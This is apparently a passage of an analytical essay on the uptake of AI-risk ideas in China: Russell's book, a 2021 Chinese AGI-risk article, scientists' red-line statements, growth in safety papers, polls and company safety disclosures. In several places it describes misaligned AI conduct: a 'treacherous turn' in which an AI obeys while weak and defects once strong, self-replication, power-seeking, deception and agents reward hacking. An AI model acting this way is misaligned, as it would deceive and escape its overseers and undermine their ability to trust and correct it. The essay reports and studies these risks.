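Mako yass had suggested that a translation might be unnecessary if the most influential people in Chinese AI already read English. At least one of them, Andrew Yao, knew Russell's book well. Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, called it a "fascinating masterpiece" and wrote that its proposed solution had opened up a new research direction. Russell printed the endorsement in CHAI's report of 30 September 2020, before the Chinese edition came out.

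Others had met Russell or his colleagues. CHAI invited 24 Chinese participants to its 2020 workshop and hosted an online meeting in April for the Tianxia Fellowship, the Chinese programme that Todd later praised. At the World Peace Forum in June, Russell shared a panel with Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan, both deans at Tsinghua. He also led a long meeting with Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs.

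So the ideas had reached some well-connected people by October 2020. We can infer little from that about everyone else in Chinese AI, and a workshop invitation doesn't show that anyone attended or agreed.

### The 2021 article on AGI

Huang Tiejun, who endorsed the Chinese edition, was writing about superhuman machines before the English edition came out. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, describes a 2015 article in which he argued that nothing fundamental prevented a machine from surpassing the human brain. He was mostly hopeful and expected such a "superbrain" to be less narrow-minded than people, though he admitted that it might turn out to be a devil.

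Liu, Zhang and colleagues were more worried in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021). They gave three sources of danger: people can't explain how a model reaches its results, algorithms and hardware fail, and a system that improves itself may become impossible to control. Huang was one of the seven authors. Another was Gao Wen, who had given a presentation on AI to Xi Jinping and other leaders in 2018.

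Much of the argument comes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The article uses Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI obeys people while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get away with it. If this can happen, good behaviour in early tests is poor evidence of good behaviour later. Liu and colleagues also repeat the example of a machine given the goal of making people smile, which does so by stimulating their facial muscles. This is the same fault Russell finds in the standard model.

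Their remedy differs from Russell's. They recommend explicit rules that limit what the machine may do, outside monitoring that can interrupt it, and a way to load human values into it. They conclude that AGI should serve people passively "rather than learning on its own initiative", whereas a machine built on Russell's principles has to keep learning what people want. They never propose making the machine uncertain about its objective. Huang's endorsement of *Human Compatible* is therefore not evidence that he had adopted its solution.

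*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls the article meandering and perhaps confused. The criticism is fair, since one part recommends developing a consciousness similar to human consciousness and another lists uncontrollable consciousness as a main source of danger. The article also proposes evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give a machine human values, then says almost immediately that reproducing the evolution of those values would be extremely difficult. The article is better evidence of what its authors had read and worried about than of a research programme.

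Liu and colleagues wrote that Chinese universities and companies were paying more attention to developing AI than to the security of AGI, and that China was behind the leading international work on the subject. Mako yass's concern was therefore reasonable, even though some leading scientists knew the literature.

### The sceptical case

In 2023 a Chinese LessWrong user, who had earlier found the country's AI safety forums full of expatriates, argued that foreigners were reading far too much into Chinese statements about AI risk. Beijing had just proposed rules for AI, and some people in the West hoped this meant China would join a treaty to limit the technology. The user thought these people understood China badly.

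The author saw the proposed rules on the data and training of AI systems as public relations and an attempt to protect social stability. A country can regulate its nuclear power stations without wanting to give up nuclear weapons. Instead of discussing the rules, people in China were complaining that the language model from Baidu, the search company, was much worse than ChatGPT.

The author thought scientists' statements deserved no more trust. Chinese researchers who deal with Western colleagues have learned which words help get a paper published, such as "diversity", "inclusion" and "no conflict of interest". A sentence about AI risk from someone at Peking University might be the same kind of politeness. A scientist who believed in the danger would have little reason to press the point at home, where people suffer more for holding odd ideas. He would have to tell a friend in the Politburo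 that some Americans sincerely wanted a treaty limiting AI, while their government was trying to cripple China's AI industry.

Finally, the author argued that Chinese members of the EA movement had spent more than five years trying to build a field of AI safety, "and I see no field". Only one group was doing technical work on alignment, and its founder, Xiaohu Zhu, was paying for it himself. Zhu, who had also produced the Chinese *Alignment Newsletter*, confirmed in the comments that a shortage of money and people was slowing the work.

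One reader objected that the post had almost no evidence and no links to Chinese sources, and others supplied some evidence. A commenter who had left China by 2015 said their interview about AI safety with a Chinese magazine got more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. Another had written about existential risk from AI with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for a Chinese academic newspaper, which had approached them after seeing their article in *Time*. These are also anecdotes, but courtesy to foreigners doesn't easily explain them, since the readers were Chinese.

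The author's replies also make the post look less bleak. Colleagues who heard about AI risk typically said that it sounded interesting and that they would consider changing jobs if a company paid well for such work. They didn't deny the risk or play it down. The author therefore wanted to hire ten graduates in Shanghai to do technical alignment research, and expected them to do more to build a field than ten expatriates in Beijing whose job was "field building".

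The courtesy theory explains a sentence added to an English paper to please a foreign reviewer, but it poorly explains the 2021 article, which is entirely about AGI risk and was published in a Chinese engineering journal.

### What scientists signed, and what they said at home

Yao and Russell held a public dialogue at BAAI's 2023 conference, where Concordia also co-hosted a full day of talks on AI safety and alignment. That year Huang signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which asked laboratories to pause the training of models larger than GPT-4 for six months. Huang's own institute hoped to train such models, so his signature is stronger evidence of concern than the conference events, which could be put down to politeness towards a distinguished guest.

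The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, produced more specific commitments. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) gives the five "red lines" that participants agreed on in Beijing. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself autonomously
- seek power
- help develop weapons
- carry out cyberattacks
- deceive people

The participants also wanted governments to require registration of models above a certain capability level, and they wanted a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and governance. The signatories included Fu Ying and Xue Lan, both of whom Russell had met in 2020, along with BAAI's leaders, the head of the AI company Zhipu, and ByteDance's head of research, who signed in a personal capacity. There is no evidence that Russell's book or his meetings persuaded any of them. Concordia AI's *Special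 Edition* (2025) reports that Chinese and foreign scientists signed another statement, the Shanghai Consensus, in July 2025.

Signing a statement on AI risk takes little effort and may lead to little further work, as at Zhipu. Its chief executive signed a statement about power-seeking and deception, but a paper the company published in the same period on how it trained its ChatGLM models defined safety in terms of toxic, harmful or controversial content. Zhipu's chief scientist said he was working on "superalignment", the alignment of systems more capable than people, but the company had released no research on it by May 2024.

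Statements to Chinese audiences are better evidence of what researchers believe, because the researchers have no Western reviewers to please. In late 2023 Gao Wen wrote two articles for newspapers under the Communist Party's training school and its publicity department, warning that AGI could lead to the "extinction of humanity". Zhu Songchun, who directs an AGI institute in Beijing, spoke to delegates of China's top political advisory body about losing control of AGI.

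*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that Chinese scientists' statements about AI risk are generally not meant to fool foreigners, since most of the speeches and articles it cites are in Chinese, appeared on Chinese platforms, and were not promoted abroad. It concedes that some scientists may talk about safety to appear as far-sighted as their famous foreign colleagues. It also warns that they generally avoid contradicting the party, though they have a good deal of freedom on questions the party hasn't decided.

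The three scientists in the essay differ a lot in what they have done about the risk. Huang says people should invest as much in responding to the risk as in developing AI, but BAAI, which he chairs, has produced little safety research. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, came to the subject later and has done more. He proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate, forming a 45-degree line when plotted against each other. His laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

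Zhou's plan for safe AGI includes a system that keeps revising its understanding of what people want. The essay compares this both to Russell's idea of a machine that stays uncertain about human preferences and to Constitutional AI, a method in which a model checks its behaviour against written principles. Because the system resembles both, its similarity to Russell's idea is poor evidence that Zhou took it from *Human Compatible*. The laboratory trained its SafeWork-R1 model, which Zhou presents as safe by design, in much the same way as other reasoning models.

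Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, was worried about existing systems. He told a conference in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when they became about as intelligent as humans, but "we have already lost control" while the robots were still rudimentary. He meant that nobody could reliably control a neural network. Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells protection for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

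### Counting papers and asking people

Writing a paper takes more work than adding a signature, and Concordia has counted papers since 2023. Its count includes those on the safety of large models or of AI for scientific research to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. The 2026 figures come from Concordia's July report, as described in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

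| Period | Papers a month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months to autumn 2023 | 6 on average | 13 |
| Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 on average | 11 |
| June 2025 | About 36 | – |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

The number of groups fell in 2024 only because Concordia made its criterion stricter, requiring a group to have a senior author on at least three such papers. The last two rows each cover a single month, which may be unusual, but an increase this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The claim that China has no field of AI safety is now wrong, whether or not it was true in early 2023.

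Not all of this research is about the problem in Russell's book. Concordia's count includes work on watermarking machine-written text, detecting faked videos and defending against people who trick a model into breaking its rules. But alignment was the most common topic in 2024, and some groups worked on questions close to Russell's. Researchers at Tianjin University built a test for power-seeking and for willingness to cooperate with other AI systems. A later issue of Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China #23*, mentions a Chinese paper that measures the risk of AI agents copying themselves.

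Concordia promotes the field whose growth it measures and takes consulting fees from companies in the region, so it isn't a neutral observer. It discloses this, and in 2024 it published its list of papers so that others could check the count.

The sceptic's complaint about jobs has proved more accurate than the one about the field. Twenty of the 28 groups in the 2026 report are at universities, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote about one paper in ten. Nick Corvino argued in an October 2026 essay that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money", because there is little philanthropy for them and the rules on non-profit work favour established institutions. EconoTimes points out that no figures are available on how much they receive. A young researcher can now work on alignment in China, but probably has to do so at a university or a state-backed laboratory.

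The polls that Concordia AI reviewed in 2024 surveyed the public, not AI researchers. In the only new one, which the news site The Paper ran that March, 63% of respondents agreed that the continued development of AI might lead to a loss of control. More than two-thirds of them were under 35. The poll didn't define loss of control, and Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) notes that the term has no established definition in Chinese writing on AI. A respondent could have been thinking of human extinction or of a chatbot that says embarrassing things. Without a survey of Chinese AI researchers, it is impossible to say whether Gao and Huang speak for many of their colleagues.

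Some Chinese scholars reject the way Westerners describe the problem. A commentary from Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS) argues that nobody can show which AI risk is the greatest, so countries choose the one that suits them. It says American talk of "existential risks" from the most advanced models presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. The commentary may be right about who benefits from the term, but that doesn't show whether the danger is real. Gao, who has no stake in Silicon Valley, has described it in similar words.

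### Standards and company practice

The Chinese term for AI safety, 人工智能安全, also means AI security, so a committee or standard with this name may deal with hackers, leaked data or banned content. Concordia found that in 2024 they usually did. One government-backed industry alliance published a safety test that checked models for "anti-humanity tendencies" and appeals for their own rights, but most of the test concerned content and data.

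Standards bodies have since begun to address risks closer to those that alignment researchers discuss. On 31 March 2026, Zhou Bowen called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the first meeting of a standards group he chairs, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). China's main cybersecurity standards committee made the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, one of its priorities for the year. Its 90-page report on agents lists 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

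Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI might escape human control but made this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. When American AI leaders called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). The scientists who signed the red lines have not persuaded China's government to slow development, though the American government also rejected the idea.

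Chinese AI companies have published very little about their own safety testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found model-specific safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. The companies may have run tests and kept the results private, so the figures are a better measure of how open they are than of how careful they are. But outsiders can't check whether a company is keeping a promise to respect red lines without seeing the results.

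Signs of change appeared in the autumn of 2026. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter included a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of the GLM-5.3 model and DeepSeek's efforts to stop its agents from "reward hacking", or collecting a reward without doing the intended task. Reward hacking is a small example of the standard model's weakness, and companies have commercial reasons to fix it because it makes their agents worse products.

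In late October, Concordia AI also reported a curb on cyber offence in Kimi, the model made by Moonshot, another leading Chinese company. Such limits mainly guard against people misusing a model rather than the model itself resisting human control.
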